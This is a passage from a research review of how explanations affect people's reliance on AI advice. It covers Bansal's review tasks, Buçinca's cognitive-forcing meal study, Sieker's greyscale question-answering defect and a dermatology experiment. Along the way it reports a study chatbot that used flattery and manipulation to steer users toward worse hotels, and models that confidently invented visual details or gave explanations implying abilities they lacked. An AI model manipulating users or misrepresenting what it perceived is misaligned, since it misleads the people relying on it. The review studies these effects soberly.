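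The distribution of Marvin's mistakes helps explain this. On the review tasks, the researchers set the threshold at Marvin's median confidence, about 89%, so half the reviews fell on each side. For both beer and book reviews, the 25 low-confidence recommendations included seven of the eight mistakes, but the other 18 were right. An explanation that encourages doubt about all 25 will also lead people to reject some good advice, and they then have to find the right answer themselves. Bansal and colleagues doubted that evidence for both sides helped people do that.

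The high-confidence half contained 24 correct recommendations and one mistake. Participants saw a one-sided explanation for each of the 25 and would have had to pick out the mistake. Researchers call such confident mistakes "unknown unknowns", and an explanation that depends on the AI's confidence gives no warning of them.

Another, simpler reason is that the adaptive explanation switched between its two forms according to Marvin's confidence, which participants could already see on the screen. Someone who accepted all 25 high-confidence recommendations on beer reviews, and judged the other 25 alone as accurately as unaided people judged beer reviews in general, would score about 89%, the same as the group that saw only confidence.

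Some participants did use a rule like this. Of the 90 people who mentioned confidence in their comments, 27% described a cut-off below which they were likely to distrust Marvin. Their cut-offs averaged 83% for beer reviews and 89% for book reviews, close to the threshold the researchers chose. People who saw explanations were about as likely to mention confidence as people who did not, so explanations had not replaced confidence as a guide.

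### Acceptance, usefulness and competence

The experiment is strong evidence about acceptance and accuracy, at least for tasks that people can do without training. It also gave participants an unusually good chance to learn when to distrust Marvin, because they found out after each answer whether it was right, which users of real systems often don't. Even so, explanations did not help them more than seeing Marvin's confidence did.

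The LIME highlights came from a widely used method, so their failure counts against that method. The LSAT arguments, which a researcher wrote, are better seen as a test of what happens when a system can argue equally well for right and wrong answers. The researcher had no reason to make the arguments for wrong options weaker, and readers could not tell from tone or length which ones to doubt. The arguments are therefore poor evidence about explanations that grow less convincing when the answer is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, did find that explanations written by a language model improved LSAT decisions. In his dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, Bansal (2021) concluded from the experiment only that current methods may not be enough to help users understand when to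 rely on an AI.

Bansal and colleagues did not ask participants how capable they thought Marvin was, so the experiment does not show whether explanations raised its perceived competence. The closest measure is a survey that asked participants whether Marvin's assistance had helped them solve the task. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations with expert highlights said it had, compared with 57% of those who saw only Marvin's confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% on book reviews, and 63% and 45% on the LSAT. More participants also found the explanations useful when an expert had chosen the highlights than when LIME had (53% against 38% on beer reviews, and 50% against 40% on book reviews). The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance and did not test them for significance.

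People liked the better-looking explanations more but did not make better decisions with them. They may still have been right that the explanations were useful. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 27% of those judging beer reviews and 32% of those judging book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster, but the researchers did not examine whether explanations saved time. A person can also find highlights useful for skimming without thinking the system is clever.

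## Choosing the carbohydrate on the plate: Buçinca and colleagues, 2021

Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, but their experiment could not show why. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggested that people rarely check each explanation because checking takes effort. Instead, people form a general view of how competent the AI is and use it to decide whether to follow the AI's suggestions. They take the presence of explanations as a sign of competence, whatever the explanations contain. If this is right, improving the explanations will do little unless something gets people to read them, and the researchers tried three ways of doing that.

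### Why people might not check the reasons

The idea rests on dual-process theory, best known from the work of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The theory distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). System 1 relies on shortcuts, which work well for most daily decisions and make up a good part of an expert's skill, but also produce predictable mistakes. System 2 can catch some of these mistakes, but it is tiring and people use it sparingly. According to *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 review, automatic reactions are fairly hard to correct at will, so telling people to be careful may not help much.

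Designers of explainable AI had mostly assumed that people would examine each explanation with System 2 and spot the faulty ones. Buçinca and colleagues thought people were more likely to apply a System 1 rule of thumb about the AI as a whole, such as that it is usually competent.

Medicine had faced a similar problem. Doctors often misdiagnose patients because they put the information together badly, not because they lack knowledge. One remedy is to teach them about common biases, and another is cognitive forcing, a step at the moment of decision that makes the doctor think, such as a checklist, a pause before the diagnosis, or a demand to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which forcing improved diagnoses more than teaching did. An earlier paper from the same group, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), more cautiously called such strategies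 promising but "not universally effective". It also described an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's recommendation.

### Swapping one ingredient

Participants saw photographs of meals, each with one ingredient that had far more carbohydrate than the others. For each meal, they had to pick out that ingredient and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. Random guessing would find the right ingredient 10% of the time and the best swap 1% of the time.

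To decide which swap was best, the researchers used a database that describes 936 ingredients by their flavour molecules. If A and B are the sets of molecules in two ingredients, their flavour similarity is the number of molecules they share divided by the number found in either:

F = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The researchers then ranked replacements by the harmonic mean of this similarity and the percentage of carbohydrate saved. The harmonic mean is high only when both numbers are high. A replacement that saves 90% of the carbohydrate but has a similarity of 10% scores 18%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%.

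The researchers simulated the AI instead of training a model. It identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the other 25%, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacements for the one with the second most carbohydrate, which contained little. The researchers designed these mistakes to look like image-recognition errors. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, followed by its top four replacements, each with an estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity.

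A careful user could have caught every mistake by noticing that a food on the plate, such as rice, was missing from the list. The two figures offered as reasons were much less useful because they measured how good a replacement was, not whether the AI was replacing the right ingredient. Swapping an ingredient with little carbohydrate for one with almost none can still look like a large percentage reduction.

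Some participants worked without the AI. Others used one of two simple explanation designs, which showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately. The second of these also displayed the AI's confidence as a percentage when the AI was uncertain. The three cognitive forcing designs used the same suggestions and explanations but changed how people got to see them:

- **On demand:** people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. The researchers expected that someone who asks for an explanation will read it.
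- **Update:** people answered first without help, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. Disagreement was supposed to make them curious about the AI's reasons.
- **Wait:** people saw a notice that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. In the meantime they might form a guess of their own to check against it.

The researchers recruited 260 Americans on Mechanical Turk. They excluded 49 who had repeatedly chosen to remove ingredients that weren't on the plate, and 12 who had used only exploratory designs that the paper does not report. The remaining 199 each answered two blocks of questions, with a different design in each. Each block had a practice question followed by 12 questions, and the AI was wrong on three of those 12. Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work. Only the top performer in each of three batches received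 a bonus, so most had little to gain by checking carefully.

### When the AI missed the main carbohydrate

Buçinca and colleagues pooled the two simple designs and the three forcing designs for their main comparisons:

| | No AI | Simple explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions: right ingredient removed | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: best swap | 17% | 35% | 33% |
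| AI wrong: right ingredient removed | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: AI's ingredient removed | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: best swap | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI wrong: AI's whole swap accepted | – | 30% | 26% |

The most striking results are in the third row, for meals where the AI overlooked the main carbohydrate. People working alone answered correctly about half the time. People who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation found the carbohydrate 8% of the time, although it was visible in the photograph. Forcing raised this to 27%, a large improvement but still far below the rate for people working alone.

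Forcing reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. The share of other wrong answers barely changed (27% and 26%), so people who stopped following the AI mostly got the answer right. People accepted the AI's complete wrong swap 30% of the time with simple explanations and 26% with forcing, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Forcing also did not improve accuracy over all the questions. The AI was right three quarters of the time, so the table implies that people removed the right ingredient in roughly 72% of those cases with simple explanations and 67% with forcing. The gain of 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong adds about 5 points to average accuracy, and the loss of 5 points when it was right takes away about 4. By the same rough calculation, the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong suggestions grew from 8 points to 19.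 Forcing therefore seems to have made people better at telling right ingredient suggestions from wrong ones, even though average accuracy hardly changed.

With forcing, people were presumably somewhat selective about when to disregard the AI, as the researchers hoped. Forcing could instead have made them ignore it at random some of the time, since in the on-demand design they never had to look at it, but the results don't fit this explanation very well. If people had ignored the AI in a random share of cases and otherwise behaved as they did with simple explanations, that share would have had to be about 46% to raise their success on the AI's mistakes from 8% to 27%. Their accuracy over all questions would then have fallen to about 50%, but it was 57%.

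People working with the AI fell far short of complementary performance. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have removed the right ingredient 75% of the time. People working alone did so only 42% of the time, so human and AI accuracy were not closely matched, as Bansal and colleagues had recommended they should be.

The experiment also provides little evidence about which forcing design to use. The researchers found no significant differences among the three, but they had little data to detect any. Their analysis of the AI's mistakes covers 663 decisions, three from each of 221 blocks, or about 44 blocks for each design that used the AI.

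### Did people dislike being made to think?

According to the paper's summary, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The direct comparisons support this only modestly. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the AI's suggestions at 3.91 with simple explanations and 3.72 with the forcing designs, and their wish to use the system frequently at 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was significant. They found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but not the task any harder (2.84 against 2.86).

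The correlations are stronger evidence. People who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong. Those who trusted it more were also more likely to remove the ingredient it suggested when it was wrong, but not when it was right. This is discouraging for anyone who uses ratings to judge an explanation interface, since higher trust predicted only harmful reliance.

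It is less clear that making people think *causes* them to trust a system less, because participants gave their ratings after each block. Someone who had noticed that the AI kept overlooking the rice would do better on those questions and also have a good reason to trust it less. This would produce the same correlations even if the designs had no effect on trust.

### People who enjoy thinking

Buçinca and colleagues suspected that forcing would mostly help people who already like to think. Psychologists call this trait Need for Cognition, and measure it by asking how much someone enjoys mental effort. The researchers used four questions from the standard test and split participants at the median score. These are the results for the choice of ingredient when the AI was wrong:

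| | High scorers, simple explanations | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, simple explanations | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| AI's ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Another wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |

The researchers concluded that high scorers benefited more. On the choice of ingredient, the two groups had similar gains of 21 and 17 points, both significant. The evidence for a difference comes mainly from the best swap, where high scorers improved significantly, from 2% to 11%, while low scorers' improvement from 3% to 6% was not significant. But a significant gain in only one group does not establish that the gains differ, and the paper reports no direct test of the difference.

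High scorers did like forcing less. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while the low scorers' ratings did not change significantly. This is awkward for developers because the people with the clearest gains would also be the most likely to complain. The results also suggested to the researchers that people who don't enjoy thinking might tolerate stricter forcing than the study used.

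The table shows that, with simple explanations, people who scored high on enjoyment of thinking followed wrong advice 77% of the time, against 50% for low scorers. The hypothesis that people follow wrong advice because they don't stop to think predicts the opposite. Low scorers did not do better as a result, because they made more mistakes of their own. Perhaps they paid less attention to everything, including the AI. High scorers may well have read the AI's suggestion and its figures, found them reasonable, and followed the suggestion.

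### What the explanations contributed

The experiment had no recommendation-only condition, so everyone who saw the AI's suggestion also saw reasons for it or could ask to see them. People given simple explanations followed 64% of the wrong suggestions. The explanations may have persuaded them, or they might have followed the suggestions even without explanations.

Testing whether explanations signal competence would take at least four groups, who see the AI's suggestions with or without explanations, and with or without forcing. If they do, adding explanations without forcing should make people accept more suggestions, both right and wrong. Adding them with forcing should help people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Buçinca and colleagues ran only the groups with explanations. They also did not ask participants how competent they thought the AI was, and the closest measure was a single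 statement about trusting its suggestions.

Other researchers have nevertheless cited the hypothesis as a finding. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, write that an explanation functions as a signal of competence, and credit Buçinca and colleagues. In the 2021 paper, Buçinca and colleagues write that studies demonstrate this, but for this claim they cite only Bansal and colleagues, who did not measure perceived competence. The results from Bansal and colleagues are equally compatible with explanations signalling competence and with people reading each argument and finding it convincing.

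The computer scientist Jessica Hullman raised a broader worry about forcing functions on Andrew Gelman's blog. She admits that such results disappoint her and make her want to ask whether all you have to do is interrupt people. She thinks this reaction is partly unfair, because the problems are important and a pause may help more than most alternatives. But she is wary of findings in which a small nudge has a big effect, because they can obscure differences in why people are thoughtless and how they respond to being interrupted. She also wants researchers not to credit a new explanation with the effect of an interruption. In the meal experiment, forcing might have worked just as well with suggestions that came without explanations.

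Hullman suspects that the hardest cases are those in which people reason deliberately but from misleading beliefs or intuitions. Making them stop and think might not help. The high scorers who followed 77% of the wrong suggestions may have been such a case.

### Whether forced thinking reaches the explanation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people think about AI explanations by measuring learning, since someone who thinks about an explanation ought to learn something from it. In their first experiment, people who saw a recommendation and an explanation made better decisions than people without help, but learned nothing about the task. In the second, people answered first and then saw both, as in the update design, and the result was the same. People both made better decisions and learned only in the third experiment, where they saw an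 explanation without a recommendation and had to reach the conclusion themselves.

The second result is a problem for the reasoning behind the update design. Committing to an answer first was supposed to make people study the explanation. Apparently, they used what they needed from it for the decision and retained none of it. Answering first may still protect people from being anchored by the AI's suggestion, which a later experiment also examined with doctors.

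In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) questioned whether overreliance comes from a lack of thought at all. Their participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. When the simulated AI was wrong, its explanation was true but irrelevant. For someone who wanted to become more flexible, the explanation might be that running made the most of the intensity that person could manage.

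In an experiment with 964 people, low scorers on Need for Cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations. They also followed the AI's mistakes more. In an earlier experiment with 316 people, the correlation between how much people learned and how much they overrelied was practically zero (r = 0.008). So people can engage with an explanation, learn from it, and be misled by it. That is hard to square with the idea that they see an explanation, take it as a sign of competence and skip the content. (This study had no recommendation-only condition either, so it leaves the original gap open.)

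It also offers a simpler explanation of why on-demand help can reduce overreliance, which is that people can't follow wrong advice they haven't seen. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues found that low scorers asked to see the AI's suggestion 21% of the time and high scorers 52%. For low scorers in particular, offering help on demand was not very different from offering none.

### More friction, mixed results

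De Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations in 2025. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), these reduced overreliance less than full explanations did. If making people put in effort were what reduced overreliance, partial explanations should have worked better, because people have to fill the gaps themselves. The result fits better with a rival account in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, since a full explanation may be easier to check.

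The kind of thinking an interface prompts also seems to matter. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people use an AI for writing tasks such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and some people had to answer short questions about the plan before judging the draft. One set of questions had them identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and another had them consider how the result would change if a key step were different. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work more demanding, and the researchers warn that combining the two sets may be useless or even harmful. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so, as with the meals, their preferences were a poor guide to what worked.

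Forcing may also have weakened a warning that worked without it. In *AI Watchdog*, 150 people talked to a chatbot that used flattery and other manipulative tactics to steer their choices, for example towards a more expensive hotel with a lower rating. People with no protection followed 71.7% of its recommendations. A warning they could dismiss, shown at the moment of manipulation, cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly lower than with no protection. The two warning groups had only about 30 people each and did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't establish that the written response did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people assign to language models, also cites work in which forcing may have made people defer more to automated advice, and mentions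 physicians worn down by alerts.

Buçinca and colleagues suggested in 2021 that an interface should use forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision. The 2026 study tested a version of this idea, in which a learning algorithm chose for each question whether to show a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on demand, or nothing. When the researchers set it to maximise accuracy, it mostly showed recommendations when the AI was right and often withheld help when the AI was wrong. High scorers in the first experiment reached 75% accuracy with this system, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI. Low scorers in the second reached 77%, compared with 73% for the AI.

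That is complementary performance, but the algorithm had an advantage no real system has. The researchers gave it information on whether the AI was right, instead of an estimate of the AI's uncertainty. They acknowledge that this was unrealistic and say they did it to keep the experiment simple. Each question had two options, so a system with this information could have scored 100% by picking the other option whenever the AI was wrong.

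## A question-answering system that could not see colour: Sieker and colleagues, 2024

Sieker and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people take explanations as a sign of competence. After every answer, they asked participants how competent they thought the system was. They had also planted a defect in the systems, so they could compare what participants believed a system could do with what it could actually do.

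### A defect the participants were not told about

The task was visual question answering, in which a system receives a picture and a question and gives a short answer. Here the system also gave a one-sentence reason. People find such questions easy. Answering them takes a few abilities that an observer can tell apart, such as recognising colours, shapes and materials and understanding the whole scene.

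The systems had learned from colour pictures. For half the items, the researchers gave the system a greyscale version of the picture. Participants always saw the colour version and did not know about the change. The researchers kept only questions that a system answered correctly from the colour picture and wrongly from the greyscale one, so they could attribute each mistake to the missing colour.

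Half of the 128 items used everyday photographs, and half used computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. A system called NLX-GPT answered questions about both kinds of picture, PJ-X about photographs only, and Uni-NLX about generated scenes only. All three had learned to give reasons by imitating example explanations.

Of the 160 participants, 80 saw only the answers and 80 also saw the explanations. Each person judged 32 items, for 5,120 judgements in total. For each item they said whether the answer was correct. They then rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the AI recognised colours, shapes and materials correctly, understood the scene, and was competent overall.

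A good explanation should have exposed the defect. Readers would notice that the system made mistakes about colour but could still handle shapes, and would rate the two abilities accordingly. Sieker and colleagues therefore expected that explanations would not raise the colour rating. They expected the rating of overall competence to rise, because the explanations would show what the system could still do.

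### How the system guessed the colour

One question asked what season a photograph showed. NLX-GPT answered "summer" when given the colour picture, and mentioned green grass and trees casting shadows. When given the grey picture, it answered "fall", "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The trees were green, but the system could not have seen that in the grey picture. Sieker and colleagues think it guessed the word from context, since trees are usually green. To a participant looking at the colour photograph, the system would appear to have noticed the trees' colour.

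In the generated scenes, the question itself often supplied the word, since 59 of the 64 questions contained a colour term. One asked whether there were more large yellow shiny objects than metal things. There were no large yellow shiny objects at all. From the grey picture, NLX-GPT answered "yes" and cited "a large yellow shiny cylinder", along with two metal spheres and a metal cube. (Even if the cylinder had existed, one yellow object is not more than three metal ones, so the reason contradicts the answer.)

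The guess may begin in the image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers for a language model to use. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, trained a simple classifier to predict an object's typical colour, such as yellow for a banana, from an encoder's output for a grey picture. On kinds of object absent from its training data, the classifier was right 40% to 44% of the time, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour. One of the five encoders tested was a version of CLIP, and NLX-GPT also uses CLIP. So the encoder may pass on information that something is usually green, even when the picture contains no green.

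### What explanations did to the ratings

For the grey pictures, median competence rose from 1 without explanations to 2 with them, for every system. Mean colour ratings rose from between 1.69 and 1.84 to between 1.93 and 2.36, although the systems had received no colour. Participants who saw explanations also gave higher ratings for shapes, materials and scenes. These are the mean ratings for grey pictures, averaged over the two systems tested on each kind of picture:

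| Rating | Generated scenes, answer only | Generated scenes, with explanation | Photographs, answer only | Photographs, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.77 | 2.10 | 1.72 | 2.31 |
| Shapes | 2.20 | 2.92 | 2.16 | 2.62 |
| Materials | 2.03 | 2.72 | 1.73 | 2.32 |
| General scene | 2.07 | 2.61 | 1.85 | 2.26 |
| Overall competence | 1.80 | 2.17 | 1.62 | 1.92 |

On generated scenes, explanations raised the colour rating by about half as much as the ratings for shapes and materials. This smaller rise for colour was partly what the researchers had hoped for. On photographs, however, the colour rating rose by about 0.6, as much as the rating for materials and more than the one for shapes.

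The questions may explain this. Only three of the 64 questions about photographs mentioned a colour, so a bare answer such as "fall" gave participants little evidence of whether the system could see colours. An explanation that correctly mentioned green trees gave them a reason to think it could.

Participants who saw answers without explanations rated the system's ability to recognise colour slightly lower than its other abilities, apparently because the mistakes made them suspicious. Adding explanations widened that gap only a little. Sieker and colleagues call this weak evidence that explanations helped people diagnose the defect.

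The explanations did not persuade participants that wrong answers were right. Participants called the wrong answers correct 99 times out of 1,279 without explanations and 86 times with them. Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations increased acceptance of wrong advice, but in this study participants could check each answer against the picture. They also noticed that the explanations for grey pictures were poor, giving every system a median rating of 1 for whether the explanation matched the picture, although the median for fluency was 4. Participants who saw explanations still rated the system higher than those who saw only the wrong answer did, even though they knew that the answer was wrong and that the explanation did not fit.

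### An automatic score that missed the difference

Researchers who build such systems often score the explanations automatically by comparing them with reference explanations. Sieker and colleagues tested one such measure, BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how similar the words of two texts are in meaning. Explanations for colour pictures scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and those for grey pictures scored between 0.70 and 0.74.

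For NLX-GPT on generated scenes, people's mean rating of whether the explanation matched the picture fell from near the top of the scale with colour (4.53) to near the bottom without it (1.53), while BERTScore fell only from 0.76 to 0.74. Comparing BERTScore with this rating is fairer than comparing it with the competence ratings, because those also depend on the answer, and every answer to a grey picture was wrong.

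The yellow cylinder example suggests why the score hardly changed. The false explanation mentioned large yellow shiny things and metal objects, as a true one would. The two would differ by only a few words, which have little effect on a measure of overall similarity.

On photographs, BERTScore correlated weakly (between 0.20 and 0.30) with all of people's ratings, including those for fluency and the system's apparent ability to recognise shapes. On generated scenes, it did not correlate significantly with any of them. A developer who relied on BERTScore would not have learned that the system could no longer see colour.

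### How much of an illusion

The phrase "illusion of competence" in the paper's title is too strong for a rise from 1 to 2, because someone who chooses 2 still disagrees that the system is competent. Some of the rise may also be justified. The grey pictures still showed shapes, so an explanation that correctly mentioned a sphere gave participants good reason to raise their rating for shapes. Their rating of overall competence might then reasonably rise too, as the researchers had predicted. Only the colour rating clearly moved in the wrong direction, and even that was a sensible inference from the evidence participants had, since a system that mentions green trees usually can see green.

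The choice of items also limits the result. Because every grey item was a wrong answer, ratings without explanations were already near the bottom of the scale, and almost any extra text might have raised them. The study had no placebo-explanation group to test this.

For the items with colour pictures, where every answer was right, mean competence ratings averaged over the systems fell from 4.48 to 4.29 when people saw explanations. PJ-X accounted for most of the fall, dropping from 4.50 to 3.71, and participants also thought its explanations matched the pictures and answers less well than the other systems' did. In their appendix, Sieker and colleagues cite the significant difference in competence ratings for right answers as further evidence that explanations make systems look more competent, but the mean ratings fell. Their conclusion that explanations raise perceived competence regardless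 of actual performance therefore holds only for the wrong answers.

The 80 people who saw explanations were probably not just more generous raters, since they rated the right answers lower. Their ratings were a poorer guide to whether the system had got the answer right. The average competence rating was about 2.8 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones without explanations, but only about 2.2 points higher with them.

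Participants also had little chance to form a mental model of one colour-blind system. The researchers told them they were assessing "an AI system", but mixed the answers of all three systems, with and without colour, to stop people from getting used to one pattern. To participants, the AI would have seemed able to see colour about half the time. Someone using a single product with a broken camera would see the same kind of mistake repeatedly and might work out the cause.

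An earlier experiment supports this possibility. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, had 280 people predict the behaviour of a visual question-answering system called Vicki. After each of 50 practice items, some participants learned what Vicki had done. They later predicted its exact answers 51% of the time, compared with 21% for people without this feedback. They also became 13 percentage points better at predicting whether it would be right. Heat maps and confidence scores made no significant difference to either kind of prediction.

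Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, reached a more favourable result. In their experiment with 90 people, explanations helped participants predict when a system would be wrong. But some explanations used labels and descriptions that people, not the system, had written for the pictures. Such explanations may help users, but testing them does not show whether a system's own reasons reveal its defects.

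Sieker and colleagues made the defect easier to find in one respect, because they asked each participant about colour 32 times. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) argues that a fault is harder to find when nobody has named it beforehand. Real users are seldom told which fault to look for.

Participants made no decisions with the systems' help, so the experiment cannot show whether a slightly better opinion of a system changes what people do. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, which planted different defects. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers and say whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. When the classifier had learned to rely on the background of the picture, most testers noticed that the heat maps did not highlight what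 they expected, yet they did not clearly reject the classifier. They rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels much more firmly, relying mainly on its predictions. As with the grey pictures, people could see that an explanation was poor without fully recognising what that implied about the system.

Given these objections, the study supports a narrower claim than its title, but the result is still a problem for explainable AI. The explanations did not expose a simple defect that the researchers had expected them to make obvious. On photographs, they gave people a false reason to think that the system could see colour.

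### Whether larger models reveal the defect

NLX-GPT writes its answers with a compressed version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but newer models can also be unreliable at reporting that a picture is grey. Chen and colleagues tested three newer open models with roughly three to seven billion parameters. Asked for the colour of the object in a grey picture, in one word, the models answered "grey" for only 15% to 23% of 708 kinds of object. They weren't just filling in typical colours, since one of them named the typical colour only 4% of the time when asked for it directly.

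Much larger models have a more basic version of the problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about pictures, without the pictures, to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. They invented licence plates and medical diagnoses, and the researchers saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and ones based on real pictures. Hidden defects of this kind are therefore not limited to small models. The study doesn't show what users would have thought of the models, because no users took part.

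Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, did ask users, showing 128 people charts and heat maps meant to explain an AI's predictions, with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol explaining the visualisation. On a five-point scale, the text raised people's agreement that they understood how the model worked from 3.61 to 3.96, and their trust in its prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. The researchers did not test whether people's understanding had improved. The texts also partly promoted the systems. In one, about a system for inspecting circuit boards, participants read that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a good reason to trust the system but does not explain its prediction.

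One possible remedy is to have another model check the explanation. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied people who judged a system's answers without seeing the picture, as a blind user might. A second model checked each visual detail in the explanation against the picture, and other software estimated how well the explanation ruled out alternative answers. On one set of questions, showing people a score that combined both results raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut their belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points.

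Such a check would probably catch the invented yellow cylinder, but the claim about green trees would pass because the trees were green. The check tests whether an explanation is true of the picture, and a system that never saw any colour can still guess it correctly.

Developers can also train a system to decline to answer when it lacks the evidence. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models to decline questions paired with a blank or wrong picture and answer those paired with the right one. Before training, the models answered 45% to 88% of the questions with blank or wrong pictures. Afterwards, they answered 3% to 18%. But training also made the models decline some questions with the right picture, 3.5% to 25% of them across four training runs of one model.

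With a system like this, users would not have to infer the defect from an explanation. However, Ahmed and colleagues did not test pictures that had only lost their colour, and these may be harder for the system. Its remaining mistakes mostly involved wrong pictures of the right kind, such as a different chest X-ray, and a grey photograph of the right scene is even closer to what the question asks about.

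## Skin photographs judged by the public and by doctors, 2026

In the experiment by Sieker and colleagues, participants could see from a colour photograph that the system's answer was wrong. Most people can't check a medical diagnosis that way. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested what explanations do in that situation. They showed AI diagnoses of skin photographs to 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. The public accepted the AI's answers more often with a language model's written reasons than with any other display, whether the answers were right or wrong. The doctors gained least from written reasons, and wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. But their accuracy had little room to fall, so this is weaker evidence that they resisted wrong advice than it may seem.

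### Two tasks, four displays and two orders

Members of the public looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. They first studied the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs that includes asymmetry, an irregular border and several colours. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI, an image classifier they had trained, classified 10 of the 12 correctly for every participant, which was close to its real accuracy.

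The doctors had a harder task. For each photograph, they typed their three most likely diagnoses, in order, into a form that autocompleted entries from a list of 445 skin diseases. Ten of their 12 photographs showed one of four conditions (atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin), and the AI was right about eight of those ten. The other two photographs came from a pool of 30 common conditions.

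Each participant saw one of four displays. The simplest showed only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, a recommendation-only condition that the meal experiment lacked. A second display added a heat map, and a third added three similar photographs from the classifier's training data. All three photographs had the same diagnosis the AI had just made, so they could only support it.

The fourth display added a few bullet points written by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could process images. The researchers gave it the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked for the reasons. Since GPT-4V received no information about how the classifier had reached the diagnosis, its explanation could be plausible but could be faithful to that process only by chance. For the public's version, the researchers instructed it to follow the ABCDE rule, skip any criterion without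 visual evidence and list only those it was certain of. The list had no place for features that counted against the diagnosis, so it was likely to be one-sided.

Half the participants answered first, then saw the AI's diagnosis and could change their answer. The other half saw the diagnosis from the start, answered, and then answered again with the AI's output hidden. The before-and-after results below come from those who answered first, since only they gave an answer that the AI had not influenced. The four displays and two orders made eight groups, each with roughly 78 members of the public and 19 doctors.

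### The public's answers before and after

The AI's help raised the public's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. That falls short of complementary performance, because anyone who copied the AI would have scored 83.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer false alarms, with accuracy on moles rising by 11 percentage points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which was not statistically significant.

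The size of the change depended on the display:

| Display | Change when AI right | Change when AI wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Text | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Because there were only two possible answers, the 21.1-point fall in accuracy when the AI was wrong is also a 21.1-point rise in agreement with its wrong diagnoses. Compared with showing only the AI's confidence, the text raised agreement with right diagnoses by 4.8 points and with wrong ones by 6.5 points.

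Neither difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.18 and p = 0.11, after adjustment for age, gender and other factors), but their sum, 11.3 points, is significant (p = 0.03). The experiment is decent evidence that the text was more persuasive than a bare diagnosis with a percentage. It doesn't establish whether the text also made people worse at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. Average accuracy was about 3 points higher with the text, but that difference was not significant either.

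### How accurate the AI must be for the text to pay off

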